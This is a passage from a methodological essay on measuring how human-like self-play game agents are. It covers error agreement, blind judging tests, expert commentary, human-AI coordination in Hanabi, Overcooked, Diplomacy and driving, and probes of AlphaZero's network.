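where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of cases that each player gets right. Suppose people choose well in 70 per cent of positions and the agent in 90 per cent, and they are both right or both wrong in 70 per cent. Chance alone would produce

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

so κ = (0.70 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66) ≈ 0.12.

In 100 such positions, the agent makes ten mistakes, five of them in positions where people also go wrong. Chance would predict three shared mistakes, so an agreement of 70 per cent, though it sounds substantial, includes only two more than expected.

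Kappa can't reach 1 in this example because the agent makes fewer mistakes than people do. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) shows that observed agreement can be at most 1 minus the difference in accuracy, so it can't exceed 0.8 here. The highest possible kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.66)/0.34 ≈ 0.41, and the agent would get this score only if people also erred everywhere it did. Researchers should report this maximum next to the result.

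Measuring agreement with kappa gets harder as agents improve. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) notes that kappa is undefined when neither player makes any errors, and a superhuman agent makes almost none in ordinary positions. Researchers can choose harder positions or test the agent without search, but the result then applies only to those conditions.

Kappa is also less precise in small samples. Two of the experiments that Geirhos and colleagues analysed had 160 images per observer. With 160 positions and the accuracies above, two players with unrelated mistakes would get a kappa between about −0.13 and 0.13 in 95 per cent of studies, so a kappa of 0.12 could easily be due to chance. With 1,600 positions, the range shrinks to about ±0.04.

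Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 image-recognition networks. People agreed with each other well beyond chance on which images were hard, and the networks agreed with each other even more. But in two of the three experiments with altered images, agreement between people and networks was close to chance level. Studies of self-play agents should also measure agreement among people, among agents, and between the two. If agents from separate training runs share mistakes with each other but not with people, they have a consistent way of playing that differs from the human one.

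A high kappa shows that two players tend to go wrong in the same positions, but not that they make the same mistakes. If the person loses a knight and the agent overlooks a checkmate in the same chess position, they count as agreeing. Identifying shared mistakes requires also counting how often both players chose the same bad move.

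## Asking people whether the play looks human

An agent's play can look human even when few of its moves exactly match human moves, and one odd habit can make it stand out even when many do. Researchers can test whether play looks human by showing people recordings without saying whether a person or an agent was playing. Judges may notice things that nobody thought to measure, but their judgments also depend on their own ideas of how people and machines behave.

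### Setting up a blind test

Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021), in *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, tested two agents on a simple task, running across a video-game map to a marked target. The agents had learned from rewards for reaching the target quickly, with no human examples and no opponent. The "symbolic" agent received only a few numbers, such as the target's direction and distance. The "hybrid" agent also received a coarse depth image of the scene.

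The researchers drew the clips at random and paired each human clip with an agent clip that had the same target. They masked a name tag. They also cut the last one to three seconds of the human clips, when the players stood still to end the recording by hand, because judges could have used that pause to identify the human players.

Sixty judges, 30 for each agent, watched the pairs side by side and chose the clip more likely to show a person. They picked the real person 84 per cent of the time against the hybrid agent and 77 per cent against the symbolic one, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Yet when judges compared the two agents directly, they usually found the hybrid more human. Those who had also seen people paired with the hybrid chose it 78 per cent of the time, while those who had seen people paired with the symbolic agent chose it 62 per cent of the time. A human-likeness score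 therefore depends on the comparison, and scores from differently arranged tests shouldn't be combined in one ranking.

A forced choice like this one keeps differences in judges' strictness from affecting the result, but it doesn't show whether both clips looked human or neither did. Ratings do show this, provided the judges also rate clips of real people without being told which clips those are, because real people don't always get full marks. In either design, the human players should be about as skilled as the agent, or judges may take the weaker player for the human.

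### The cues judges use

In *Navigates Like Me*, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) identified three behaviors that might have shown that the two agents weren't human: they swung the camera wildly, ran into walls and sometimes moved oddly slowly. The researchers trained a new version of the hybrid agent with penalties for all three behaviors and a finer choice of turns. The new version reached the target about as fast as the others.

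They then recruited judges online, 50 for each old agent and 92 for the new one, and showed each judge six pairs. The median judge picked out the person in five of the six pairs with either old agent, but in only three with the new one. Like the old agents, the new one was trained without human play. It moved more like a person because its designers penalised the habits that looked wrong, so the result doesn't show that rewards for success alone lead to human-like movement.

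Milani and colleagues also sorted 395 of the judges' explanations for their choices. Judges most often mentioned smooth movement, responsiveness to the surroundings and an apparent goal. Accurate judges tended to associate smooth movement with people, but inaccurate judges more often took it as a sign of a machine, apparently because they expected machines to move perfectly.

Judges' experience with video games made no measurable difference to their accuracy, and their confidence did not reliably indicate whether they were right. They were as confident about the new agent, which they judged correctly half the time, as about the symbolic agent, which they usually judged correctly.

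Some of the disagreement arose because judges were asked which clip moved more like a human "in the real world". One judge rejected a clip because its jump would have injured a real person, while another accepted a collision with a wall because distracted players do that. A study of strategy should ask directly which side a person was playing.

### Indistinguishable, or too few judges?

Milani and colleagues let an agent pass if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the judges' median accuracy included 50 per cent. This rule makes passing easier with fewer judges. If judges are right in 7 of 10 trials, the interval for their accuracy runs from about 35 to 93 per cent, so the agent passes. If they are right in 140 of 200, the interval runs from about 63 to 76 per cent, so the agent fails even though the judges' accuracy is still 70 per cent.

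A sounder rule reverses the burden of proof. Before the test, the researchers decide what they will count as practically indistinguishable, say an accuracy between 40 and 60 per cent, and the agent passes only if the whole interval lies in that range. (Accuracy far below 50 per cent also means that judges can tell the two apart, though they mistake the agent for the person.) Near 50 per cent, the interval extends on each side by about

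1.96 × √(0.25 / n)

where n is the number of independent judgements. That is 18 percentage points for 30 judgements, 10 for 100 and 5 for 400. With 100, even a perfect imitation would pass only about 8 per cent of the time, because judges would have to be right exactly 50 times. It takes about 260 judgements to give a perfect imitation an 80 per cent chance.

The 92 judges of the new navigation agent made 552 judgements, but they all watched the same six pairs of clips. Adding judges makes the verdict on those clips more precise but reveals little more about the agent. So few clips can easily miss a rare habit, so it is better to show many clips to a few judges each.

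The median is also a coarse measure when each judge sees six pairs. If every judge had a 57 per cent chance of being right on each pair, the expected median would still be three out of six.

### Two small panels from 2026

Luqman, Nizamani and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization*, tested agents that control a simulated hand in tasks such as opening a door or hammering in a nail. The agents chose among macro actions, which are short sequences of movement learned from human demonstrations, so the results are not evidence about self-play. The study used 22 judges and followed a procedure from *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025), which had used 19 judges.

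In one test, judges compared clips in pairs and picked the one that looked more human. Clips of people won 71 per cent of their comparisons, and clips of the best agent won 54 per cent. Most of the agent's comparisons were with other agents, so the 54 per cent doesn't show how often judges preferred it to a person. In a separate test that paired agents only with people, judges took the best agent for the human 43 per cent of the time.

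Each judge saw 21 pairs, the number that seven competitors make, so each competitor's average probably rests on 132 judgements (22 judges × 6 pairs), with a margin of error of about 8 points. That is enough to conclude that people were ahead of the best agent, but the order of the top four agents, at 54, 52, 51 and 48 per cent, could be chance. The test against people had 528 trials for ten agents, or about 53 each. The figure of 43 per cent therefore has a margin of about 13 points, which is too wide to show whether judges could recognise the best agent.

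The choice of clips also made the agents look better. For each agent and task, the researchers ranked 25 runs by success and human-likeness, then drew clips from the top five. If only five of the 25 runs look human and those five rank highest, judges see only human-looking play. Using the same procedure for every agent doesn't fully remove this bias, because an erratic agent gains more from it than a consistent one. The best agent failed in 39 per cent of its runs, and randomly chosen clips would have shown some of those failures.

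In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (Hösch, Sestini and colleagues, 2026), 15 people played a two-against-two shooting game against three kinds of team. In the first, a language model chose among trained skills. The second followed hand-written rules. The third used a single network trained first by self-play and then against a scripted team. When asked which team was most human-like, nine participants chose the language-model team, five chose the team partly trained by self-play, and one chose the rule-based team.

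Hösch and colleagues report p = 0.027 for the difference from an even three-way split, although a standard chi-square test on these counts gives about 0.04. Much of the difference comes from how few votes the rule-based team received. If voters had no preference between the other two teams, their votes would still split nine to five or wider 42 per cent of the time. The study therefore can't show that the language-model team looked more human than the network team.

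The best team scored 2.8 on a five-point scale of human-likeness, below the neutral score of 3. The participants knew that they were facing AI, which may have lowered their ratings. There were no human opponents for comparison, so we don't know how a person would have scored. Some participants may also have been rating skill rather than human-likeness, since the language-model team won 25.6 per cent of its games against people and the network won 1.1 per cent.

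### What experts have said about strategy

Few untrained judges can tell whether a backgammon opening is sensible, though they can spot jerky camera movement in a video game. Claims about strategy have therefore usually relied on experts, who normally know which player is the machine.

Experts found the backgammon program TD-Gammon's play both sound and unorthodox. According to the encyclopedia article *TD Gammon*, the expert Bill Robertie judged it a competent advanced player, and better than any earlier backgammon program. It played the opening rolls 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1 by separating its two rearmost pieces, while experts then preferred "slotting", leaving a piece exposed in the hope of building a strong position. Tournament players tried TD-Gammon's move and did well with it, and slotting disappeared from tournaments within a few years. Theory changed because players tested the move in their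 own games, which is stronger support than commentary.

AlphaGo's most famous move, the 37th in the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, surprised the commentators, who almost all said that no human would play it. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) explains that the often-quoted estimate of a 1 in 10,000 chance of a human playing the move came from AlphaGo's imitation network, which had learned from about 30 million moves by strong players. The move therefore can't have come from copying alone. The program's search and its value network, trained on self-play games, evidently outweighed the imitation network's low estimate. Lee called AlphaGo "creative". Professionals have since taken up openings that AlphaGo's successors favour, such as early invasions of the corner, but this doesn't show that move 37 itself changed theory.

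In 2019, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm reported that Pluribus, their program that learned six-player poker by self-play, followed one of players' existing maxims and broke another. Players had long advised against "limping", or entering a hand by merely matching the minimum bet, except from one particular seat. Pluribus tried limping early in training and gradually dropped it. But it made far more "donk bets" than professionals, who tended to regard them as a mistake. A donk bet is when a player ends one betting round with a call and then bets first in the next. Both habits are easy to count, and the maxims were older than the program, so the developers could not have devised them to fit its play. It is hard to credit Pluribus with any later change in poker theory, because professionals were already studying with other programs.

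For Stratego, in which players hide the identity of their pieces, experts have reached different verdicts on two self-play programs. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) say much of DeepNash's play is what one would expect from a top player. It usually put its flag on the back row behind bombs and rarely put bombs on the front row. In one game it chased a strong piece with an unidentified scout, a weak piece, as if the scout were its strongest, and the opponent lost a valuable spy trying to capture the scout. Perolat and colleagues call this bluffing. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion, approved of DeepNash occasionally leaving its flag unprotected, but he was a co-author of the paper and had helped to improve the program.

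*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) introduced a much stronger program, Ataraxos. It beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws, even though Niemeijer knew it would not adapt to him. Players said its style differed from that of top humans. It more often put bombs in the front two rows and its flag in a back corner, which people consider hard to defend. It kept its scouts longer and made its pieces harder to identify from their movements. It used some familiar bluffs sparingly and made other bluffs that people consider too risky. Players also credited it with familiar strengths, such as long-term positional play and punishing mistakes.

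DeepNash and Ataraxos learned the same game by self-play, yet observers described their bomb placement in opposite terms. So a strong player may not need to place bombs the way people do, even though DeepNash's placement resembled theirs. DeepMind told Sokota and colleagues that DeepNash's code no longer works, so the two programs can no longer be compared directly. We also don't yet know whether Ataraxos will change how people play.

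### How commentary goes wrong

People easily find reasons for a move once they have seen it. Perolat and colleagues explain that DeepNash's scouts start both near the front and further back, which lets it investigate enemy pieces early and late in the game. If all the scouts had started at the front, the part about the early game would still have worked as an explanation, and if they had all started at the back, the part about the late game would have. An explanation that fits every possible result is not evidence that the program follows expert wisdom.

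Knowing who won also affects how people describe the play. Players said that Ataraxos seemed unnaturally lucky, that its gambles always paid off, and that some were arrogant. When a program wins nearly all its games, observers have few failed gambles to remember. If the same gambles had failed, players might have called them reckless.

Human vocabulary can also suggest more than anyone has observed. Perolat and colleagues say that they use words such as "deception" and "bluffing" for convenience, as a human observer naturally would. But bluffing can follow from arithmetic alone. Suppose a poker player bets 1 into a pot of 1, and a share q of such bets are bluffs. An opponent who calls wins 2 against a bluff and loses 1 otherwise, for an average of

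2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1

This is zero when q = 1/3. Opponents can safely fold if the player bluffs less often, and they profit by calling if the player bluffs more often. *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026) similarly reports that in hidden-information games, the more a player bluffs, the more opponents expect it and the less each bluff is worth. A program trained only to win can therefore learn to bluff at a suitable rate without modeling what its opponent believes.

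A more informative test would change what the opponent knows. Researchers could take positions in which the program chases a strong piece with a hidden scout, reveal the scout to the opponent, and see whether the chase stops. If it does, the chase depends on the opponent not knowing that the piece is a scout, which is the part of "bluffing" that an experiment can check. The code for Ataraxos is public, so researchers could try this now.

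To keep reputation from influencing experts, a study would give them games by programs and by strong people in the same format, without names, results or thinking times. Thinking times could identify Ataraxos, which took about 1.3 seconds per move, faster than people play. Famous games are unsuitable because experts may recognise them. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, for example, makes all 20 games of that series available to replay. DeepNash's opponents in its 50 ranked online matches didn't know they were facing a program, so someone could have asked them afterwards whether they thought they had played a person.

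To avoid hindsight bias, researchers can ask experts to predict moves before seeing them. They stop each game before a move, and several experts independently write down how likely they think each option is and why. If, for example, the experts give an average probability of 30 per cent to the moves of strong human players and 10 per cent to the program's moves in comparable positions, the program is departing from their expectations more than the human players do, even if its moves seem sensible afterwards.

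The estimate for move 37 was close to a prediction of this kind, because the imitation network had learned its probabilities before the match. But people singled out that move because it was surprising. To describe AlphaGo's style, we would need the network's probabilities for all the moves AlphaGo played in the match, including the ordinary ones.

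## Letting the agent play alongside people

Playing with people tests whether an agent and its partners expect the same things of each other. A teammate has to respond to an odd move at once, and the team loses points if the teammate misreads it. An expert who comments on a finished game, by contrast, has time to find a reason for the move.

An agent needs an accurate idea of how people play to work with them, but not to beat them, so winning doesn't test whether it has one. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) explain why with two small games in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. In the competitive game, the agent picks an option that guarantees it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 if the opponent replies badly. In the cooperative game, both players receive the same reward. The agent picks an option that gives each player 8 points if its partner replies well,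 but only 1, the worst possible result, if the partner does something else.

Many cooperative games also depend on conventions. A convention, such as driving on the left, is one of several equally good ways to coordinate, and it works only if all partners follow it. Drivers know which side to use from everyday shared knowledge, since they can't work it out from the laws of motion.

### The lever game

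Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, they receive its reward, which is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

Two copies of a self-play agent can settle on, say, lever 4 and score 1 every time. Another training run might settle on lever 7. Each run ends up with one of the nine levers worth 1 point at random, so two separately trained agents match one time in nine and score about 0.11 on average. They would score 0.9 if both chose the odd lever, but self-play trains agents to avoid it because any other lever scores higher when the partner is a copy.

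Other-Play keeps the copy as a partner but randomly relabels the game for it. The agent maximises

J_OP(π) = average over φ of J(π¹, φ(π²))

where J is the expected score, π¹ and π² are the two partners' policies, and φ is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. In the lever game, φ can swap any of the nine equal levers. It can't move the odd one, which pays a different amount. The possible policies then compare as follows:

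1. If the agent always pulls lever 4, its relabelled copy is equally likely to pull any of the nine, so they earn 1/9 ≈ 0.11.
2. If the agent spreads its choices over the nine, they still earn 0.11.
3. If the agent always pulls the odd lever, so does its copy, and they earn 0.9.

In Hu and colleagues' experiment, agents trained this way chose the odd lever and coordinated with others they had never met.

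People might choose that lever too, since it is the only one that stands out. But they also use clues that Other-Play does not use. With ten levers in a row, two people might both pull the first, just as friends who lose each other in New York might both go to a famous landmark. Game theorists call such choices focal points. Other-Play finds what strangers with nothing in common should do, which may differ from what people do.

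### Private codes in Hanabi

In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own. They work together to play the cards in each of five colours in order from 1 to 5, for up to 25 points. Three mistakes end the game. A player can use one of a limited number of hints to point out all of a partner's cards of one colour or number. Good teams use conventions to make a hint convey more than its literal content.

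Self-play agents can settle on any code that works between copies of themselves. Carroll and colleagues mention Hanabi agents that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) calls such codes "handshakes".

Cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs, exposes these codes cheaply. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, varying the random seed and the network design:

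| Training method | Score with its own copy | Score with separately trained agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With a card-prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four methods scored almost the same when an agent played with a copy of itself, so those scores did not reveal the failure in the first row. The card-prediction task trains the agent to predict whether each of its cards is playable, which encourages it to rely on the information it has about them. Other-Play shuffles the colours, so a code such as "red means play your newest card" stops working. Some codes still work because they don't depend on which colour is named. For example, one Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

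Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each played one game with an agent trained with both additions and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the first agent and ran out of lives in 45 per cent of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85 per cent with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. An agent that plays well with agents from near-identical training runs may therefore still play badly with people.

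An agent can be easy to work with without playing like an experienced person. When Hu and colleagues played with an agent trained with Other-Play but not the card-prediction task, it tended to use colour hints to tell them to keep a card. Experienced players don't usually do this, but Hu and colleagues found it easy to understand. Success in a team is evidence that an agent's play is compatible with people's, but compatible play isn't necessarily similar.

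A good score also doesn't mean that people like the partner. In 2021, Ho Chit Siu and colleagues had people play Hanabi with an Other-Play agent and with SmartBot, a rule-based program. The scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly all measures, including trust and teamwork. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) notes that SmartBot uses common human conventions, which may explain the preference. Researchers can measure such opinions with the questionnaires from *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026). In one of the studies behind them, 94 people played Hanabi with another person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent.

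Other-Play also requires a list of the relabellings that leave the game unchanged, and finding them is computationally hard. Cui and colleagues avoid this problem by training a series of agents, each to play well with the previous one, and get competitive results in cross-play. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) presents a method that learns the symmetries instead, including some that are not relabellings.

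### Missing an obvious hint

Someone who wants strawberries but doesn't speak the shopkeeper's language might wave a red hat, because both are red. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features*, tested whether self-play agents learn to use such similarities. In their game, two players hold five cards each, marked with a number and a letter, and both can see all ten. One player, the hinter, knows which of the partner's cards is the target and shows one of their own cards as a hint. If the target is 2B and the hinter also has a 2B, most people would show that card.

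Agents with standard networks found the target 85 to 87 per cent of the time with the partner they had trained with. With separately trained partners they found it 27 to 30 per cent of the time, about the same as the 28 per cent expected from guessing. A standard network treats its possible moves as unlabelled outputs, so nothing in its design connects the move "show 2B" with a 2B in the partner's hand, and the agents in each training run developed their own code.

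Ma and colleagues then tried a network that receives a description of each possible move together with the cards. Its training runs fell into two groups. Agents in one group hinted with the card most similar to the target and scored 77 per cent when paired with each other. Agents in the other group hinted with the least similar card and scored 71 per cent together. Pairs from different groups scored close to zero. The average over all pairs was 37 per cent, about what an even split between the groups would produce.

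Ten students supplied hints for 150 games. Other students found the target 75 per cent of the time, and agents from the similarity group found it 77 per cent of the time. These agents chose the same card as the human guesser in 80.7 per cent of games, compared with 40.7 per cent for a standard network. They could also handle less direct hints. For example, the partner might have 1B and 2A, and the hinter 1B and 3C. The hinter would show 1B if 1B were the target, so if the hinter shows 3C, the target must be 2A.

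None of these agents had seen human play, so self-play can arrive at a rule that people find obvious, but it can just as easily arrive at the opposite one. In this version of the game, the similarity group scored somewhat higher with their own partners (82 per cent against 72), so a developer who kept the best runs would tend to keep the human-like ones. In a second version, with cards numbered 0 to 19, both groups scored over 90 per cent, so a developer choosing by reward would have no reason to prefer the human rule. Only the similarity group played with people, and a study that reports only such a group makes self-play look more reliably human-like than it is.

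### Sharing a kitchen

Carroll and colleagues built a simple version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait, and serve the soup. They used five kitchen layouts, some too cramped for two cooks to pass each other easily. They compared self-play agents with agents that had practised with a model of human play. That model was trained on about eight games between people per layout. In testing, they used a second model, trained on different human games, in place of people.

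The self-play agents did very well when paired with copies of themselves. When paired with the human model that stood in for a person, their scores fell so far that they struggled to match an agent that imitated people. The human model's mistakes explain only part of the drop, because an agent trained directly with that model did much better.

Carroll and colleagues then had 60 people each play all five layouts with one type of agent. The agents that had practised with the human model scored higher than the self-play agents in three layouts and about the same in the other two. The overall difference was significant (p = 0.01) when the researchers excluded 41 games in which people did nothing, stopped early or seemed to be testing the agent instead of cooking. With those games included, the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

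The recordings suggest that play with people went wrong because of habits that do no harm when the self-play agent's partner is a copy of itself. In one kitchen, the agent used only the top pot and waited there for soup while its human partner filled the bottom one. In another, it went round the counter in only one direction and kept colliding with people until they gave way.

People learned to work around the agent's habits, which probably explains why the gap was smaller with people than with the stand-in. A test of shared understanding should therefore report scores from the first few minutes separately, because later scores also reflect how well people have learned those habits.

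Agents may not need human data to avoid such habits. Carroll and colleagues suggested that training one agent on many layouts might force it to learn more general ways to coordinate. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies both the kitchens and the self-play partners, and its agent did better than earlier methods in a test with 73 people. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trains an agent to cope with several deliberately incompatible conventions. In one layout, people scored higher with this agent than with an expert human partner (p = 0.045). The ordinary self-play convention suited about half of the situations where conventions mattered, and the agent needed the other conventions for the rest.

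A varied set of training partners can still lack preferences that people have. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is the efficient choice but a person might prefer tomato soup. An agent trained with a pool of self-play partners ruined the tomato soup because all its partners had made onion soup.

### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

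In Diplomacy, players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe and reveal their orders simultaneously. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without human data, on versions of the game in which players can't send messages.

In the two-player version, DORA averaged 78 per cent, after a correction for luck, over 26 games against top human players who had been allowed to practise against it first. This version is zero-sum, so DORA didn't need to share its opponents' conventions. An agent trained specifically to beat DORA won about 90 per cent of games against it, so DORA's play was far from perfect.

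With seven players, winning usually requires temporary allies. One player's unit can support another's attack, but only if the support order exactly matches the attack. Two allies may have several equally good attacks and gain nothing unless both choose the same one. Bakhtin and colleagues tested the seven-player version by placing one agent among six copies of another. If the agents were equally good, each would average one-seventh of the total score, or 14.3 per cent.

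| Single agent | Six copies of | Single agent's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DORA | SearchBot, which combines a model of human play with search | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from the second run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Agent that started from human play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent that started from human play | DORA | 3.2% |

Poor play alone can't explain DORA's 11 per cent, because SearchBot did far worse when it played among DORAs. An agent from one run of DORA also did badly among agents from another, which suggests that the two runs had settled on different equilibria. The comparison with people is indirect, since SearchBot is only modelled on them.

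### Anchoring search to human play

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, make an agent pay for departing from human play. Their search maximises

U(π) = u(π) − λ D(π, τ)

where u(π) is the expected score of policy π, τ is a network trained to imitate people, and D(π, τ) measures how far π departs from it, using the same D as the Jensen–Shannon divergence but with natural logarithms. The number λ sets the price of departing. If the other players' policies stay fixed, the best compromise gives each action a probability proportional to

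τ(a) × exp(u(a)/λ)

Suppose people choose order A 90 per cent of the time and order B 10 per cent, but B's expected score is 0.1 higher than A's. With λ = 1, the agent chooses B 11 per cent of the time. With λ = 0.1 it chooses B 23 per cent of the time, and with λ = 0.01 it almost always chooses B. If people never choose an order, the penalty for choosing it is infinite, so the agent never chooses it either.

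In seven-player Diplomacy, an agent with λ = 0.1 predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitation network and scored 1.4 times as much as that network when playing against copies of it. With λ = 0.001, the agent predicted human orders better than search without the penalty and scored about 5 per cent higher against the same opponents, which were modelled on people.

DORA predicted only 29.1 per cent of human orders. The agent that started from human play and was then trained further by reinforcement learning predicted 37.8 per cent, although it beat SearchBot easily. Starting from human data evidently doesn't keep an agent's play close to people's.

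The same idea helps in chess. The original Maia study found that search made Maia worse at predicting human moves. Jacob and colleagues used 50 simulations per move but gave Maia's own probabilities more weight, and Maia's accuracy for players rated about 1900 rose from 53.2 to 54.3 per cent. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) later added the penalty to training as well as search. All these agents resemble people at least partly because of τ, so the resemblance isn't evidence of what self-play discovers unaided.

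### Driving without human examples

The main evidence on the other side comes from driving. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on 1.6 billion kilometres of driving in the Gigaflow simulator, without using any human driving data. They report in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* that "robust and naturalistic driving emerges entirely from self-play".

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used self-play to train a policy that beat earlier systems on three driving benchmarks, including tests among recorded human drivers. They also compared its driving with human references and found it realistic. In simulation, the policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents.

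The third measurement is weak evidence of how the policy would drive with people. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes Gigaflow's figure of more than 3 million kilometres between incidents as the result of a self-play evaluation, in which the policy drives among its own copies. It is the equivalent of the 24 points that Hanabi agents score when they play with their own copies. The tests among recorded drivers are much more relevant, but a replayed car follows its recorded path whatever the policy does, so it can't respond by giving way, hesitating or misunderstanding.

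Training can also depend on human knowledge even when it uses no human driving data. According to Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Gigaflow needed nine individually tuned reward terms and random variation in the training conditions to produce natural and cautious driving. *SHRED* (2026) adds that every road user in Gigaflow moved by the same physics and received goals in the same way, and that variety came mainly from adjustable settings given to the policy. The agents also received exact information from the simulator that, as *Pictura* (2026) points out, a real car's sensors can hardly supply.

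Some of the human-like behaviour must have come from these choices. Copies of an agent could avoid each other equally well on the left or the right, so if they reliably keep to the side that people use, they must have learned this from the maps or the rewards. But they could learn to give way at a narrow gap from self-play alone. The claim that natural driving emerged from self-play is therefore more convincing for giving way than for choosing a side of the road.

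Cornelisse and colleagues tested what self-play learns with much less guidance. Their policy earned 1 for reaching its destination and lost 1 for a collision or for leaving the road. The maps, starting positions and destinations came from real traffic recorded by the company Waymo. They compared this policy with one that also paid a penalty, much like Jacob and colleagues', for departing from a network trained on 30 minutes of human driving:

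| Measure, among replayed human traffic | Self-play only | With 30 minutes of human driving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trips completed without a collision or leaving the road | 96.7% | 96.8% |
| Trips with a collision that the policy caused | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Realism score, out of 1 | 0.680 | 0.725 |

A policy trained by self-play alone completed most of these nine-second scenes, but it drove very fast, cut in and squeezed through narrow gaps. It stayed fairly close to the paths people had taken, averaging 2.4 metres off sideways but 13.3 metres ahead or behind along the road. Cornelisse and colleagues attribute this speed to the training objective, which gives less weight to rewards that arrive later. People want to arrive on time, but not as early as physically possible. Policies with the human anchor took an average of 64 time steps to finish a scene, compared with 38 for self-play alone,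 and they kept longer gaps and gave way at junctions.

More realistic driving wasn't always safer. A network trained only to imitate 52 days of human driving had the highest realism score (0.755) but caused collisions in 1.6 per cent of trips, more than twice the anchored policy's rate.

Gigaflow's richer rewards may have prevented the same aggressive driving, so this experiment doesn't refute the Gigaflow result. Later projects are still working on the problem. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* tried to reproduce Gigaflow's approach with other software, but its policies did not perform as well. *SHRED* trains cars, cyclists and pedestrians together without human demonstrations and gives each type its own physics, rewards and goals.

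Cornelisse and colleagues used recordings and simple automatic drivers in place of people, and say it is still unclear how well the results carry over to real roads. A linked driving simulator, with people controlling the other cars, would be a safe next step. At a four-way stop, for example, researchers could measure how often the person and the policy both go or both wait, and compare that rate with the rate for pairs of human strangers.

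## Looking inside the network for human concepts

A driving policy may give way at a junction because its network represents the other car's right of way, or because it has learned to brake whenever something approaches from one side. Watching it drive may not reveal which. Researchers can look for the difference in the network's activations, the numbers its layers compute when choosing an action. Most of this work uses chess, where players have named hundreds of concepts and programmers have written formulas for many.

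### How a probe works

A probe is a simple model that researchers train to read a chosen concept off a network's activations. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, applied probes to a program that had never seen a human game. Their procedure had six steps:

1. They defined each concept as a calculation on the position. "Can the side to move capture the queen?" gives 1 or 0, while mobility gives a score. They took 93 concepts from the hand-written evaluation formula of Stockfish 8 and programmed 116 more, including forks and pins.
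2. They drew positions from recorded human games and calculated each concept's value. A typical probe had 100,000 positions for training and 30,000 for testing.
3. They ran every position through AlphaZero's network and recorded the activations, 16,384 of them in each of 20 layers.
4. For each concept and layer, they fitted a linear model, g = w·z + b, where z is the list of activations and w holds one weight for each. A penalty on the weights made the model rely on only a few activations. The network itself stayed fixed.
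5. They scored the model on the test positions.
6. They repeated the process with controls, and with copies of the network saved at different points in training.

The score for a graded concept is

r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c is the true value in a position, g is the probe's prediction and c̄ is the average true value. Suppose four positions have mobility scores of −2, 0, 0 and 2, and the probe predicts −1, 0, 0 and 1. The squared errors add up to 2 and the squared differences from the average to 8, so r² is 0.75. For yes-or-no concepts the score is twice the accuracy minus 1, which gives 0 for guessing and 0.8 for 90 per cent accuracy.

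The probe has to be simple because a powerful model could compute the concept directly from the positions of the pieces. Three control probes guard against the same problem. One used the raw board as input instead of the activations, and another used activations from a network with random weights. The third was trained to predict random numbers and scored zero everywhere. If a probe can predict a concept as well from the raw board as from the trained network's activations, a high score doesn't show that the network learned the concept.

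### What AlphaZero's network contained

A longer preprint with the same title, by McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), gives more detail on individual concepts:

| Concept | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Stockfish's overall evaluation | r² above 0.75 after ten layers, from 64,000 training steps onwards |
| Whether the opponent threatens mate in one | High accuracy, rising through the whole network |
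| Stockfish's scores for threats and for imbalances between the two sides' pieces | Readable from early layers, much less so from later ones |
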